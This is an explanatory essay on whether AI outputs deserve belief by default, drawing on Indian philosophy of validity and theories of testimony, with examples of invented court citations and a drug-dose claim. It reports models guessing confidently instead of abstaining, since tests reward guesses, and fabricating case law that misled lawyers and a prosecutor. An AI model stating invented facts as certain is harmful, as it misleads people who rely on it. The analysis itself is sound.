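# Intrinsic and extrinsic validity of AI outputs, and how to verify what a model claims

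## What does it mean for a claim to be valid in itself?

A claim is intrinsically valid if it counts as true, or as worth believing, without further confirmation, and extrinsically valid if that status depends on something else, such as a good source, agreement with other evidence, or success when someone acts on it. The terms translate a pair from classical Indian philosophy, *svataḥ* and *parataḥ prāmāṇya*. AI systems now draft court papers, answer medical questions and solve mathematics problems, which raises the question of whether anything they produce deserves belief on its own or only because something else confirms it.

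An output is anything a model produces, such as a paragraph, a program or a picture. A claim is a statement in an output that can be true or false. One output may contain dozens of claims, only some of them worth believing. Warrant is whatever makes it reasonable to believe a claim, whether or not the believer can state it. Most people have excellent warrant for believing that the Earth goes round the Sun, but would struggle to say what it is. Logicians use "validity" in a different sense. They call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, so a valid argument can have a false conclusion.

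### How a language model produces a claim

A language model learns in two main stages. During pre-training, developers adjust it to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, across billions or trillions of examples of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nobody labels these examples true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. During post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer and, in fields such as mathematics and code, answers that they can verify, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. To answer a user's question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text, repeating until the answer is complete. No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. Some systems add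 a web search or a calculation, and many models write out intermediate reasoning first, but the model still produces the claim as a likely continuation of the text before it.

Language models learn fluency far more easily than truth. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns that recur in every document, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that an open-source model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates. A false or unsupported claim that a model states as fact is usually called a hallucination. These errors come from fitting a model to the statistics of language, not from producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do. Post-training does not remove them all, partly because most tests give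 a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on a test of short factual questions. Counting only right answers would rank o4-mini above gpt-5-thinking-mini, by 24% to 22%, but o4-mini got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined to answer the rest.

Readers have trouble allowing for this because polished prose used to take education and editing, which made it some evidence of the writer's competence, as *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A model can produce it with almost no effort. With no other signal, the study's 81 participants rated fluent fabrications at 6.28 on average and true texts at 5.78, a difference well within chance. With a display of how much verified support each text had, the true texts were rated 4.15 points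 higher than the fabrications, though the display in the experiment was always right, which a real one would not be. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers, even where the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models it tested are now long out of date, but this finding is about how readers judge answers.

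### Three example claims

Consider three claims that a model might produce in answer to a question:

- The number 2^67 − 1 is not prime.
- A named court decided a named case.
- A certain dose of a certain drug is safe for a given patient.

The arithmetic claim concerns a 21-digit number, and nothing that happens in the world could change whether it is true.

The court claim concerns a past event that should have left a public record. Claims of this sort often go wrong in practice. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, removed a Mississippi judge from a case about teaching in schools. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Dechert, reports that a law clerk had used an AI tool on an order in the case that cited a nonexistent appellate decision. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material,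 had found 1,398 such decisions by May 2026. By late October, *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (Ott, 2026) was referring to a public database of more than 2,000.

The claim that a dose is safe is a prediction about one patient, and no single record is enough to verify it. Its truth depends on the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines. It also depends on what "safe" means, since almost any drug harms someone and a doctor has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

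### What the word "validity" runs together

What makes a claim true is different from how people recognise that it is true. A claim that a court ruled a certain way becomes true on the day the judges hand down the judgment, but a lawyer may recognise this only years later, when she finds the judgment in a database. The same distinction applies to warrant. A pharmacist's reliable memory for doses may give her warrant for what she believes, even if she has no idea how reliable it is. Philosophers describe this as the difference between knowing something and knowing that one knows it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology in Classical Indian Philosophy* describes schools that disagreed over whether the first brings the second with it. It is therefore consistent to hold both that a claim gets its validity from how it came about, without later confirmation, and that people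 can find out that it is valid only by checking.

A claim can also be true without warrant, or warranted but false. A model that guesses birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries, but nobody has any warrant for believing the lucky answer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which answered a question about the latest Summer Olympics with Tokyo. Everything in the training data supported that answer, but Paris had hosted the Games by the time the paper was written. The dose claim could be false for the same reason, since doctors may have stopped using a dose that every guideline in the training text recommends.

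There is also the question of whether a claim deserves belief by default or needs support first. On the first view, a reader may believe a claim until a defeater turns up, meaning a reason that contradicts the claim or exposes a fault in its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this attitude "Innocent until reasonably challenged". On the second view, the reader should suspend judgment until something supports the claim. Most people believe a stranger's directions by default but want much more evidence before acting on a stranger's investment tip. The choice matters a lot for the court claim, because a reader who believes by default will accept a citation unless it looks odd, and invented citations seldom do. English judges have told lawyers to take the second approach. Under *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, a 2025 ruling, lawyers who research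 with AI, or rely on someone who did, have a duty to check the results against authoritative sources such as the National Archives' database of judgments.

### Four senses of "valid in itself"

An output might be **believable on being understood**, meaning that anyone who understands it has all they need to believe it. "2^67 − 1 is odd" comes close, because repeated doubling gives an even number and subtracting one leaves an odd one. "2^67 − 1 is not prime" does not qualify, because a reader can fully understand it without knowing whether it is true. The same applies to the court claim and the dose claim. On a weaker reading, understanding what someone asserts entitles a hearer to believe it until a defeater appears. These last three claims could qualify on that reading, but only if the default trust people give to what others tell them also extends to a machine's output, which is a substantial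 assumption.

A claim might instead be **provable from its content**, which means that proving it takes work beyond understanding it but requires no outside facts except logic and arithmetic. Anyone with a computer can establish the arithmetic claim from the number alone, whether a mathematician, a model or a coin toss produced the sentence. The work becomes easier if the output comes with a certificate, which is extra data, such as the number's factors, that lets a simple procedure confirm the answer. The verifier is the person, program or other model that does the checking.

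The court claim cannot be valid in this sense, because a false citation has the same form as a true one and rereading it won't reveal the difference. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor in England decided to continue the prosecution of a child, relying on an appeal decision called *R v J*, cited with a year and a case number. No such decision exists. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes the events from a High Court judgment and adds a Guardian report that the citation apparently came from an AI response during an internet search. The written record of the prosecutor's decision referred to the case three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days after it was made, and the mistake came to light only when the child's lawyers received the record in October.

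The dose claim depends on both intrinsic and extrinsic validity. Given a limit in milligrams per kilogram and a patient's weight, anyone can redo the multiplication. But the limit comes from clinical trials and the weight from a set of scales, and if either is wrong, the patient will get the wrong dose even if the arithmetic is correct.

A third candidate is a claim **backed by the process that made it**. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a process that mostly yields truths produced it, and the idea carries over to outputs: a claim is good because it came from a good model, whether or not anyone has checked it. This stretches "in itself", because the process lies outside the sentence. The label is defensible only because nothing further has to happen once the claim exists. All three example claims could qualify, but reliability on one kind of claim is poor evidence of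 reliability on another, and Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason for that. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are errors picked at random. The model's verdict on an item counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They then prove that

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

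Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ, which they argue is small after pre-training, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training text gives no clue to the date, the model can do little better than chance on the test, so its error rate there approaches one half and its error rate when generating approaches one. A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

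The parties' names in an obscure court case don't reveal which court heard it or when, much as a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. The standard dose of a common drug, however, appears in thousands of documents, though none of them mentions the patient in question. So a model could be an excellent source on ordinary doses and a bad one on minor case law, and a single accuracy figure would hide the difference.

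How far "the process" extends is also open to argument. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) compares a clinician who consults a general-purpose model alone with one who uses the same model inside a larger system. That system looks up the relevant passages of an accredited guideline and points out where sources disagree, and the clinician must check and sign each entry before it goes into the patient's record. The dose claim is much better supported in the larger system. But most of the improvement comes from the guideline and the clinician, so calling it intrinsic to the output would leave "intrinsic" with very little meaning.

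Last, a claim might be **vouched for by the model**, which can attach a probability, a stated confidence or a line of reasoning to its answer. A model can add "I am certain" to any of the three claims, so the signal must carry information about individual answers to be useful. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), a study of models' decisions to keep, withdraw or bet on their answers, one model keeps 99% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, so its decisions are useless for telling which to believe. Other models' signals do carry this information, which the study can explain without assuming that any model looks inward. The information may still not reach the reader. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal probabilities. These probabilities can be reasonably well calibrated, meaning that they match the share of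 answers that are right, while people who see only the model's ordinary explanations overestimate its accuracy. A confidence signal is useful only if it has tended to accompany right answers, so this kind of validity also depends on the reliability of a process.

### Terms that look alike

Research on language models uses "intrinsic" for hallucinations that conflict with the input and "extrinsic" for those that conflict with the training data. Bang and colleagues treat both as separate from whether the answer is true. If a supplied document places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but is still an intrinsic hallucination. Usage varies, however. Kalai and colleagues also count a conflict with external reality as extrinsic, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes how definitions shifted as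 models moved from specific tasks to open-ended writing.

Internal and external validity are properties of experiments. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes internal validity as whether access to AI caused the difference a trial measured, and external validity as the range of people, tasks and settings to which the finding extends.

Internalism and externalism are theories of justification. An internalist requires the believer to have access to good reasons, while an externalist can accept a reliable process instead. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models approximate the reliable process but lack the reasons. This distinction differs from the one between intrinsic and extrinsic validity, because an unchecked answer from a reliable model may be justified on an externalist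 theory and also count as valid in itself, in the process sense.

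## Is a belief valid by default, or only once confirmed?

Kumārila Bhaṭṭa, who worked in India in the first half of the seventh century, held that people may treat what they see, infer or hear as valid until something shows otherwise. Philosophers of the rival Nyāya school replied that validity always depends on something further, such as a good source or a successful action. Nearly every school of Indian philosophy took a side (Łucyszyna, 2021, *Sāṃkhya on the Validity (prāmāṇya) and Invalidity (aprāmāṇya) of Cognition*), and writers were still restating the positions in the seventeenth century.

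The dispute was urgent for religious reasons. Kumārila belonged to Mīmāṃsā, the school that interpreted the Veda, the oldest Hindu scriptures. The Veda prescribes expensive rituals that are supposed to lead to heaven, which nobody can test while alive. In *Indian Logic Part 02*, Shah reports that Jayanta, a ninth-century Nyāya philosopher, said Mīmāṃsā writers took up the general question only to settle it for scripture. Their arguments still apply to any cognition (*jñāna*), a single event of awareness such as seeing a pot or understanding a sentence. Cognitions last only a moment, but they leave beliefs behind.

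### Kumārila's thesis

Łucyszyna illustrates the choice with a man who sees a lake while travelling through a forest. If he thinks validity is intrinsic, he holds that the causes of his cognition, such as his eyes and the lake, also make it valid. He accepts that there is a lake unless he later sees a glade there or learns that his eyes are diseased. If he thinks validity is extrinsic, he holds that it requires extra conditions, such as healthy eyes and a suitable distance, and he does not accept that there is a lake until he has confirmed it, for example by drinking from it. The classical authors argued about both where validity comes from and how people find out about it.

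Kumārila considered four combinations of intrinsic and extrinsic validity and invalidity. He thought it contradictory for both to be intrinsic. If both were extrinsic, a fresh cognition would have no character until something else came along. Kamlashila and Jha, in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, quote this objection from his verse 35. If invalidity were intrinsic and validity extrinsic, on Shah's account, nobody would act on a mistake, because they would recognise it immediately. That leaves Kumārila's own view, that validity is intrinsic and invalidity extrinsic. The weak point in this argument is the claim that a cognition cannot start out undecided, and Jayanta later said that it does.

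Kumārila states the thesis in verse 47 of a chapter of the *Ślokavārttika*, his commentary in verse, and gives the detail in verse 53. McCrea (2018) translates the main passages in *Justification, Credibility and Truth*. For Kumārila, a cognition is valid simply because it is a cognition. It loses its validity if a later cognition shows that the object is different, or if someone discovers a defect in what caused the first one. Both are defeaters in the sense of the previous section.

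The stock example is a man who mistakes a piece of mother-of-pearl for silver. He reaches for it without waiting for confirmation, just as he would for real silver. He is entitled to believe it is silver until he looks more closely and sees shell, or learns that something is wrong with his eyes.

In verses 59 to 61, Kumārila allows that the correction can itself be mistaken. If the man then discovers that a coloured lamp made the object look like shell, the second cognition is overturned and the first is valid again. Kumārila adds in verse 60 that nobody should suspect a defect without evidence of one, and in verse 61 that people look no further after three or four cognitions. McCrea reads "three or four" as a rule of thumb. Kumārila denies elsewhere that later agreement makes a cognition more valid, so the fourth cognition in a series is no more valid than the first.

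### The regress argument

Kumārila's main argument against his opponents goes like this:

1. Suppose that a cognition, A, is valid only once another cognition, B, confirms it.
2. B might be the discovery that A had a good source, a further cognition that agrees with A, or the experience of acting on A and succeeding.
3. Whichever it is, B is also a cognition, so by the same rule it is valid only once C confirms it.
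4. C needs D, and so on without end, so no cognition is ever valid.
5. If the opponent replies that B needs no confirmation, he has to say what makes B better than A. If nothing does, then A needed no confirmation either.

The challenge in the last step also appears in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, Ganganatha Jha's translation of a work by the eighth-century Buddhist Śāntarakṣita, who quotes the Mīmāṃsā case to answer it. According to the same passage, defeaters do not start another regress, because the cognition that overturns A is valid by default and needs no prior confirmation. Dasgupta (1922), in *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 1*, gives a related argument against testing cognitions by their agreement with the facts. People know the facts only through further cognitions, so such a test compares earlier knowledge with later knowledge.

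Kumārila's argument shows that if any cognitions are valid, some must be valid without confirmation. It doesn't show that all of them are, which is what he wanted to prove. An opponent can end the chain of confirmations by naming a kind of cognition that deserves acceptance without confirmation and explaining why. Nyāya and Buddhist philosophers both tried to do this.

### Truth, or the power to convince

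Kumārila's verses are brief, and the three commentators whose work survives disagree about what *prāmāṇya*, the word for validity, means in them. Umbeka wrote around 700 or somewhat later, Sucarita probably in the tenth century, and Pārthasārathi in the eleventh.

| Commentator | What validity is | Its origin | Shell taken for silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbeka | Truth | The ordinary causes of the cognition | Never valid, though reasonable to accept until the error shows |
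| Pārthasārathi | Truth | The cognition itself, which makes it appear true | Never valid, though it appeared so |
| Sucarita | The power to convince someone that a thing is so | The cognition itself | Valid until a later cognition overturns it |

For Umbeka, a cognition is valid if it agrees with its object, and its ordinary causes produce this agreement without needing any special merit. Pārthasārathi objected that verse 53 would then make no sense, because the cognition of silver was false from the start and had no truth to lose later. He also thought this reading undermines the regress argument, since a cognition could owe its truth to some merit in its cause, such as good eyesight, without anyone knowing about the merit. A regress arises only if someone must find out that the source is good before believing the cognition. He concluded that Kumārila was talking about how cognitions appear.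 Each one appears true on its own account, and a later one may remove that appearance.

The modern scholars John Taber and Dan Arnold raised another objection to Umbeka. They argue that if truth comes from a cognition's causes, people can tell which cognitions are true only by examining those causes, so in practice validity is extrinsic after all. McCrea answers by citing Umbeka's comment on verse 60. Umbeka says there that once a definite cognition has arisen and no contradiction or defect has come to light, a rational person should not suspect error merely because cognitions sometimes turn out wrong, and he does not ask anyone to examine the causes first.

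Sucarita asked what validity could be beyond the definite conviction that "this is a pot". On his reading, when a man mistakes a shell for silver, his cognition really is valid until he notices the shell. McCrea thinks this reading fits Kumārila's text best because it takes verse 53 literally, and he suggests that justification without truth may be all that people need.

This is a persuasive reading of Kumārila, but it is harder to accept as a theory of what to believe. McCrea describes Sucarita's validity both as convincingness and as justification, but a belief can be convincing without being justified. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with fabricated texts suggests that fluent writing convinces people whether or not it is true. Someone deciding whether to rely on a claim wants to know if it is true, and they cannot learn that from its validity in Sucarita's sense.

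All three commentators would still advise the man with the shell to believe what he sees until he has a specific reason not to.

### Nyāya's reply

Nyāya philosophers used mirages to argue that if a cognition guaranteed its own validity, nobody would ever walk towards water that wasn't there. This argument works against a strong version of Kumārila's view, on which a cognition establishes that it is valid, but not against a weaker version, on which people need nothing further to treat a cognition as valid. Kataoka (2016), in *A Critical Edition of the Prāmāṇya Section of Bhaṭṭa Jayanta's Nyāyamañjarī*, finds that Jayanta attributes only the weaker version to Kumārila's side when presenting their case, though he then attacks both.

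Jayanta's better argument concerns verse 53. True and false cognitions are both cognitions, just as people and posts both stand upright. Someone can't tell whether a cognition is true merely from having it, any more than they can tell a person from a post merely by seeing that it is upright. Jayanta therefore calls every new cognition doubtful, meaning only that nobody has yet grasped its validity, not that people feel unsure.

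He did not conclude that people should wait for confirmation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nyāya generally holds that people assume their cognitions are true and certify them only when someone raises a challenge. They do this by identifying the cognition's source ("I saw it", "I inferred it", "a reliable person told me") or by pointing out that acting on it worked. Vātsyāyana, who wrote the oldest surviving commentary on the school's founding text, answered the regress argument by observing that people do certify cognitions in this way and then carry on with practical activity, which would have stopped if every certificate needed another.

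This shows that the chain ends, but not that people are right to end it where they do. Jayanta argued that a thirsty man who drinks the water has a kind of experience that illusory water never gives anyone who is awake, so the experience needs no further test. An opponent might then ask why nobody tests the original cognition directly. According to Shah, Jayanta's answer is that people don't pause to test a cognition as it arises, but act on it and then see whether the action succeeds.

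Another difficulty was that successful action seems to require a valid cognition, but only successful action shows that a cognition is valid. *The Theory of Truth in the Classical Nyaya System* (Shida, 2004) compares the answers of three Nyāya philosophers. Uddyotakara, in the sixth or seventh century, relied on rebirth without a beginning, which meant that even a newborn's first cognition has support from successful actions in earlier lives. Shida points out that this leaves no room for mistakes, since those earlier lives would have included failures too. Jayanta and the tenth-century philosopher Vācaspati dropped the requirement that a cognition be confirmed before someone acts on it. Vācaspati notes that farmers sow their fields even though a drought may ruin the harvest.

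Jayanta accepted that certifying a cognition of water adds little once someone has drunk the water, but he thought people learn from such successes which kinds of source to trust. Successful treatments confirm medical texts, and this supports the general rule that a reliable person's words are valid. People can then apply the rule to claims they cannot test. Jayanta wanted them to do so particularly before a costly action whose result nobody can observe, such as a Vedic ritual. Vācaspati extended the idea to ordinary life. Once people have repeatedly confirmed cognitions of a certain kind, they can infer that a new one of the same kind is valid before they act on it.

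### Familiar cognitions and texts without authors

Some Buddhists rejected the choice between the two theories. A verse Jha translates in *The Tattvasangraha* describes their position that some cognitions are valid in themselves, others become valid through something else, and no fixed rule covers them all. Kataoka traces the view to the seventh-century Buddhists Devendrabuddhi and Śākyabuddhi. The cognitions valid in themselves include familiar perceptions, since repetition has removed every reason to doubt them, while unfamiliar perceptions need outside support. This would end the regress, because a chain of confirmations could stop at a familiar perception. Jayanta mocked the view's supporters as people who fancy themselves intelligent, and argued that familiar cognitions also get their validity from outside. He had a point, because a perception becomes familiar through earlier successes,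 which are external to the perception itself.

A fourteenth-century survey attributes to the Buddhists the view that cognitions are invalid until something confirms them. Łucyszyna notes that scholars find no support for this attribution in the Buddhist texts.

Mīmāṃsā writers needed one more premise to protect scripture. When a sentence misleads people, the speaker is usually at fault, through ignorance or a wish to deceive, for example. The Veda, they said, has no author, human or divine, so no one can ever discover a fault in its author. Nor can experience contradict what it says about heaven. They concluded that the Veda is valid by default and that nothing will ever defeat that validity. Śāntarakṣita replied that people composed the Veda, which in his view was enough to refute the argument. Jayanta objected that speech is valid only because a reliable person spoke it, so denying that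 the Veda has an author would remove its only support. He defended the Veda by arguing that God wrote it.

### Is an output a cognition?

None of these philosophers wrote about machines, and the scholars cited so far do not apply the philosophers' views to machines. What follows extends the classical positions, and a follower of any of the schools could dispute it.

Suppose a lawyer reads the earlier claim, that a named court decided a named case, in a model's answer. Kumārila's default covers cognitions, which are moments of consciousness, so she has to assess her own cognition, the one that arises when she reads the sentence and takes the case to be real, rather than the text on her screen. Whether the model has cognitions is a separate question that doesn't affect her decision. The model is one of the causes of her cognition, roughly as the eyes are when someone sees a lake, and its faults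 are defects in the cause. This also assumes that reading a machine's sentence can give someone a cognition of the fact it describes, as hearing a person can, and the Indian schools disagreed about how that works even for people.

On Umbeka's view, an output could be valid in its own right. He says that smoke has validity in relation to fire even when it makes nobody aware of anything, because smoke does not occur without fire. By that standard, a citation would be valid if citations of its kind occurred only when the cited case was real. Citations in an official series of law reports come close to meeting this standard, but those that a language model writes without looking anything up do not, because models produce the same form of words whether or not the case exists.

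### The court claim under each view

Suppose the case does not exist, but nothing about the citation looks odd and the lawyer knows of no fault in the model. On Kumārila's view, she is entitled to believe the case exists. If she searches a database of judgments and finds nothing, she has a contradicting cognition and is no longer entitled to that belief. She may then wonder whether the database is incomplete and try another. By the third or fourth search the question will probably be settled, as Kumārila predicts in verse 61.

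Among his commentators, Umbeka and Pārthasārathi would say that her original belief was never valid, though she was reasonable to hold it, while Sucarita would call it valid until the search failed. In Sucarita's sense, the prosecutor's belief in the invented decision *R v J* could have been valid until the mistake came to light, because nobody had found a reason to doubt it. That would not have helped the child facing prosecution. Umbeka and Pārthasārathi tie validity to truth, so their sense is better for anyone who wants "valid" to be a reason for relying on an output.

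A Nyāya philosopher would let the lawyer form the belief but expect her to certify it if anyone challenged it. Knowing that a model wrote the claim doesn't show that the claim is reliable, so she would have to rely on success in action. Winning in court would be weak evidence that the case exists, because a brief can succeed with an invented case in it if neither the judge nor the other side looks the case up. Reading the judgment is the better test, equivalent to drinking the water. Jayanta's demand for certification before a costly action fits a court filing well, although he was worried about results that nobody can observe, while she can find a judgment in minutes.

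On the mixed Buddhist view, whether she needs support for a citation depends largely on what she already knows. If the model cites a famous decision that she has read and used for years, her recognition of it may need no support. But she does need support for an unfamiliar case, even if its citation looks similar.

The argument from authorless texts applies only to a text with no defective cause of any kind, so it cannot be assumed to cover a model's output. Nobody composed the model's sentence, and there may be no wish to deceive behind it, but it could still be false for many other reasons, from errors in the training text to the developers' choice of what to reward.

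### Is a hallucination rate a defect?

The example so far assumes that the lawyer knows nothing against the model, but most lawyers know that models invent cases, and some know roughly how often. Kumārila's default still applies if this amounts only to knowing that error is possible, but not if it counts as discovering a defect in the source.

Umbeka's comment on verse 60 seems to support treating a belief as valid by default. A rational person should not doubt a definite cognition merely because others have gone wrong, and a hallucination rate measures how often others have gone wrong. Eyes, memories and human researchers also have error rates. If any error rate above zero removed validity, nothing would be valid, and the result would be the all-encompassing doubt that Kumārila's followers called the blindness of the world.

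However, a rate can also be evidence of a defect. Łucyszyna's example of a defective cause is diseased eyes, which still see many things correctly. They count as defective because the disease explains the errors and is present whenever the person looks. Invented citations have a similar explanation, because a model can't work out the date of an obscure judgment any more than it can work out a stranger's birthday. This cause is present whenever a model supplies such a citation without looking it up, even when the citation is correct.

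A model's average error rate across everything it says is little help in judging this citation, and comes close to Umbeka's bare possibility of error. But a high error rate on minor case law, with a known cause that is still present, is a defect in the source. Under verse 53, the citation is then no longer valid by default, and the lawyer should not believe it until she has looked it up. The English judges' rule in *Ayinde* requires much the same.

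Verses 59 and 60 also describe how a belief could become valid by default again. If she learns that the tool takes its citations from a database of real judgments rather than writing them from memory, she no longer has her reason for suspecting this citation. She would still have to ask whether the tool reports the judgments accurately.

It's less clear what Kumārila should say about a model that has the same weakness but invents only one citation in a thousand. In his theory validity is either present or absent, so he can't say that a defect matters a little. If a rare defect removes the default validity of a model's claims, then every known blind spot of a human expert does the same to the expert's claims. If it doesn't, Kumārila needs a threshold, which the verses don't contain.

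The sources also differ on whether the lawyer must look for defects. Umbeka, as McCrea presents him, does not require her to look. In Dasgupta's stricter version of the Mīmāṃsā view, doubt is unnecessary once people have taken all necessary care to look for faults and found none. On that version, a lawyer who has never asked how her research tool finds its cases cannot treat its results as valid by default, even if she has heard nothing against the tool.

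### What AI researchers have borrowed

Researchers have begun to use ideas from Nyāya in AI systems, though mainly its methods of reasoning and its list of knowledge sources. Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, trained two small open models on logic puzzles with six-stage solutions. The stages are stating what is in doubt, naming the source of each piece of evidence, arguing for an answer, testing it by assuming the opposite, checking for fallacies, and concluding. According to the paper, the larger model solved all ten test problems after training on 55 examples, although only four of its answers followed the six-stage format.

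Other results in the same paper make the improvement doubtful. The scores for each type of problem add up to four correct answers, not ten. In a direct comparison, with answers cut off after 256 tokens, the trained model and the original both scored 40%.

In the final stage, the model labels its answer as either definitive knowledge or a hypothesis that needs verification. The same process produces both the answer and the label, so the label is not the independent certification that Nyāya philosophers had in mind. The format may make a bad argument easier to spot, but it does not settle whether to believe a model's conclusion by default or only after confirmation.

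*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) comes closer to certification by source. It describes a system for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as an email search. Each time the agent uses a tool, separate software makes a signed record that the model cannot forge. The system then sorts the agent's claims by Nyāya categories and compares them with the records. "Alice sent you 3 emails" counts as perception, and the number must match the record. "Alice seems worried" counts as inference, and requires that emails from Alice exist. A claim that cites a website counts as testimony, and the agent must have opened the page. The system labels claims with no such support "ungrounded", which would include a court citation from the model's memory.

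Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios. It caught 91% of the errors he had planted and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. Claims with full support from the records were right 98.7% of the time, and ungrounded claims 71.2% of the time. At that rate, a reader who believed ungrounded claims by default would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. However, the planted errors may differ from those agents make in real use.

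Basu calls the system an engineering adaptation of Nyāya, not an interpretation of it, but it handles the regress much as Vātsyāyana did, by checking claims without also checking the source it relies on. The software compares the agent's claims with the tool's records and assumes the tool's data is correct. If the email search returns the wrong number, a claim that repeats that number will pass.

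## Can a model's word be believed as a person's word is?

People learn most of what they know from other people, including their own names. Philosophers call what people tell each other testimony, whether it is a stranger's directions or a witness's statement in court. If people are justified in believing each other by default, the reason they are justified determines whether a reader can believe a model's output by default too.

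### Hume and Reid

In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) describes a stranger who says that she grew up in Spokane and that the weather there is nothing like Seattle's. The listener has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. On the usual reading of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, the listener should wait for evidence, because people may rely on testimony only because they have often seen it match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces testimony to perception, memory and inference. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought the listener could believe her unless he had a reason not to. According to Freschi (2017), in *There is only "Philosophy"*, Reid held that God gave people two matching tendencies, one to tell the truth and the other to believe what they hear.

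Hume's view applies to models unchanged, because it gives nobody's word a special standing. A reader needs evidence that the source is reliable, whether it is a person or a machine. Reid's view is harder to extend, because it depends partly on speakers' tendency to tell the truth. Readers still tend to believe what they read, but they can't assume that a model tends to be truthful. Developers try to train models to be truthful, but readers need the kind of evidence Hume required to know whether the training has worked.

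### Burge's Acceptance Principle

In 1993 the American philosopher Tyler Burge defended a version of Reid's view that doesn't depend on God or on human nature. Under his Acceptance Principle, a person may accept whatever a source presents as true, provided that the person understands it and has no stronger reasons against it. Graham reconstructs the argument like this:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign, though not a certain one, of a rational source.
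2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings form mostly true beliefs and correct their mistakes.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

The obvious gap is that lying can be perfectly rational. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may be acting sensibly, but she is using her reason against that function, and a listener who knows of no special motive to lie can presume that the speaker isn't doing so.

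The argument is not limited to human beings, which makes it the most promising one for extending the default to machines. Graham notes that it would cover a Martian or an intelligent blob.

Graham accepts the principle but doubts that Burge has derived it from the nature of reason. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. Very few sperm fertilise eggs, for example, though that is their function. Much of what people report comes from perception, and Burge later gave up the claim that perception must be reliable in normal conditions. Reason might also have the function of leading the reasoner to the truth without having the function of passing it on to others. Speaking is an action, so someone who lies to prevent a great harm may have weighed her practical reasons correctly, without any conflict within her reason. If Graham is right, the reliability of testimony may depend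 on contingent facts about how people live together, and it would be rash to extend the default to a source that doesn't share that life.

Step 1 is less secure when the source is a model. An intelligible sentence used to be excellent evidence that somebody with beliefs had composed it. A model learns to write from text by rational people, so its sentences still show that such people exist, but not that any of them believed this particular sentence. For example, a model's citation to an invented case is intelligible, though nobody believed it before the model produced it. Even if a capable model is itself a rational source, reasoning alone doesn't reveal which court decided an obscure case.

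Burge's theory also makes a reader's default entitlement to believe a text depend on what she knows about its source. The entitlement requires that her understanding is working properly and that accepting what she understands is reliable in normal conditions, roughly those in which humans evolved language and she learned her own. She keeps the entitlement if she leaves those conditions without noticing. Readers learned language from human speakers, so machine text plausibly takes them outside normal conditions. Someone who mistakes an AI answer in search results for an ordinary web page would still be entitled to believe it, which may be fair. But a lawyer who knows she is reading an AI answer has a reason to hesitate, so the theory gives the better-informed reader the weaker default.

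### Trustworthy speakers in India

*Our epistemic dependence on others* (Picascia, 2023) describes a similar dispute between Nyāya and Buddhist philosophers. The founding text of Nyāya defines testimony as the assertion of a trustworthy person. Vātsyāyana explains that such a person has direct knowledge of the matter and wants to communicate it faithfully, and Jayanta later allowed indirect knowledge as well. On this view, a listener who knows the language gains knowledge from a trustworthy person's well-formed sentence, even without evidence that the person is trustworthy. A false statement is only an imitation of testimony.

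The Buddhist Dignāga, in the sixth century, thought a listener must infer that a statement is true from the speaker's record on matters she could verify. Dharmakīrti, a century later, rejected this inference. He argued that honesty is a hidden mental quality, that people can fake its outward signs, and that someone who was right yesterday may be wrong today. In his view, unless the listener can verify the statement in some other way, she can infer only what the speaker meant to express.

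Jayanta replied that this confuses having knowledge with confirming that one has it. He imagined a patient who refuses a doctor's prescription until she has independent evidence that it works. Patients who did this as a rule would stay ill more often. Like Kumārila, he did not count the mere possibility of error as a reason for doubt. The Buddhists could answer that it is sensible to take the medicine without *knowing* that it will work. Picascia thinks this answer leaves them with a puzzle, because they also held that successful action depends on knowledge, and people constantly act successfully on what others say.

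The example supports trusting doctors because most doctors are competent and mean well. Jayanta also expected people to test everyday claims by acting on them, but someone who tests a model's suggested dose by taking it could be harmed if the dose is wrong.

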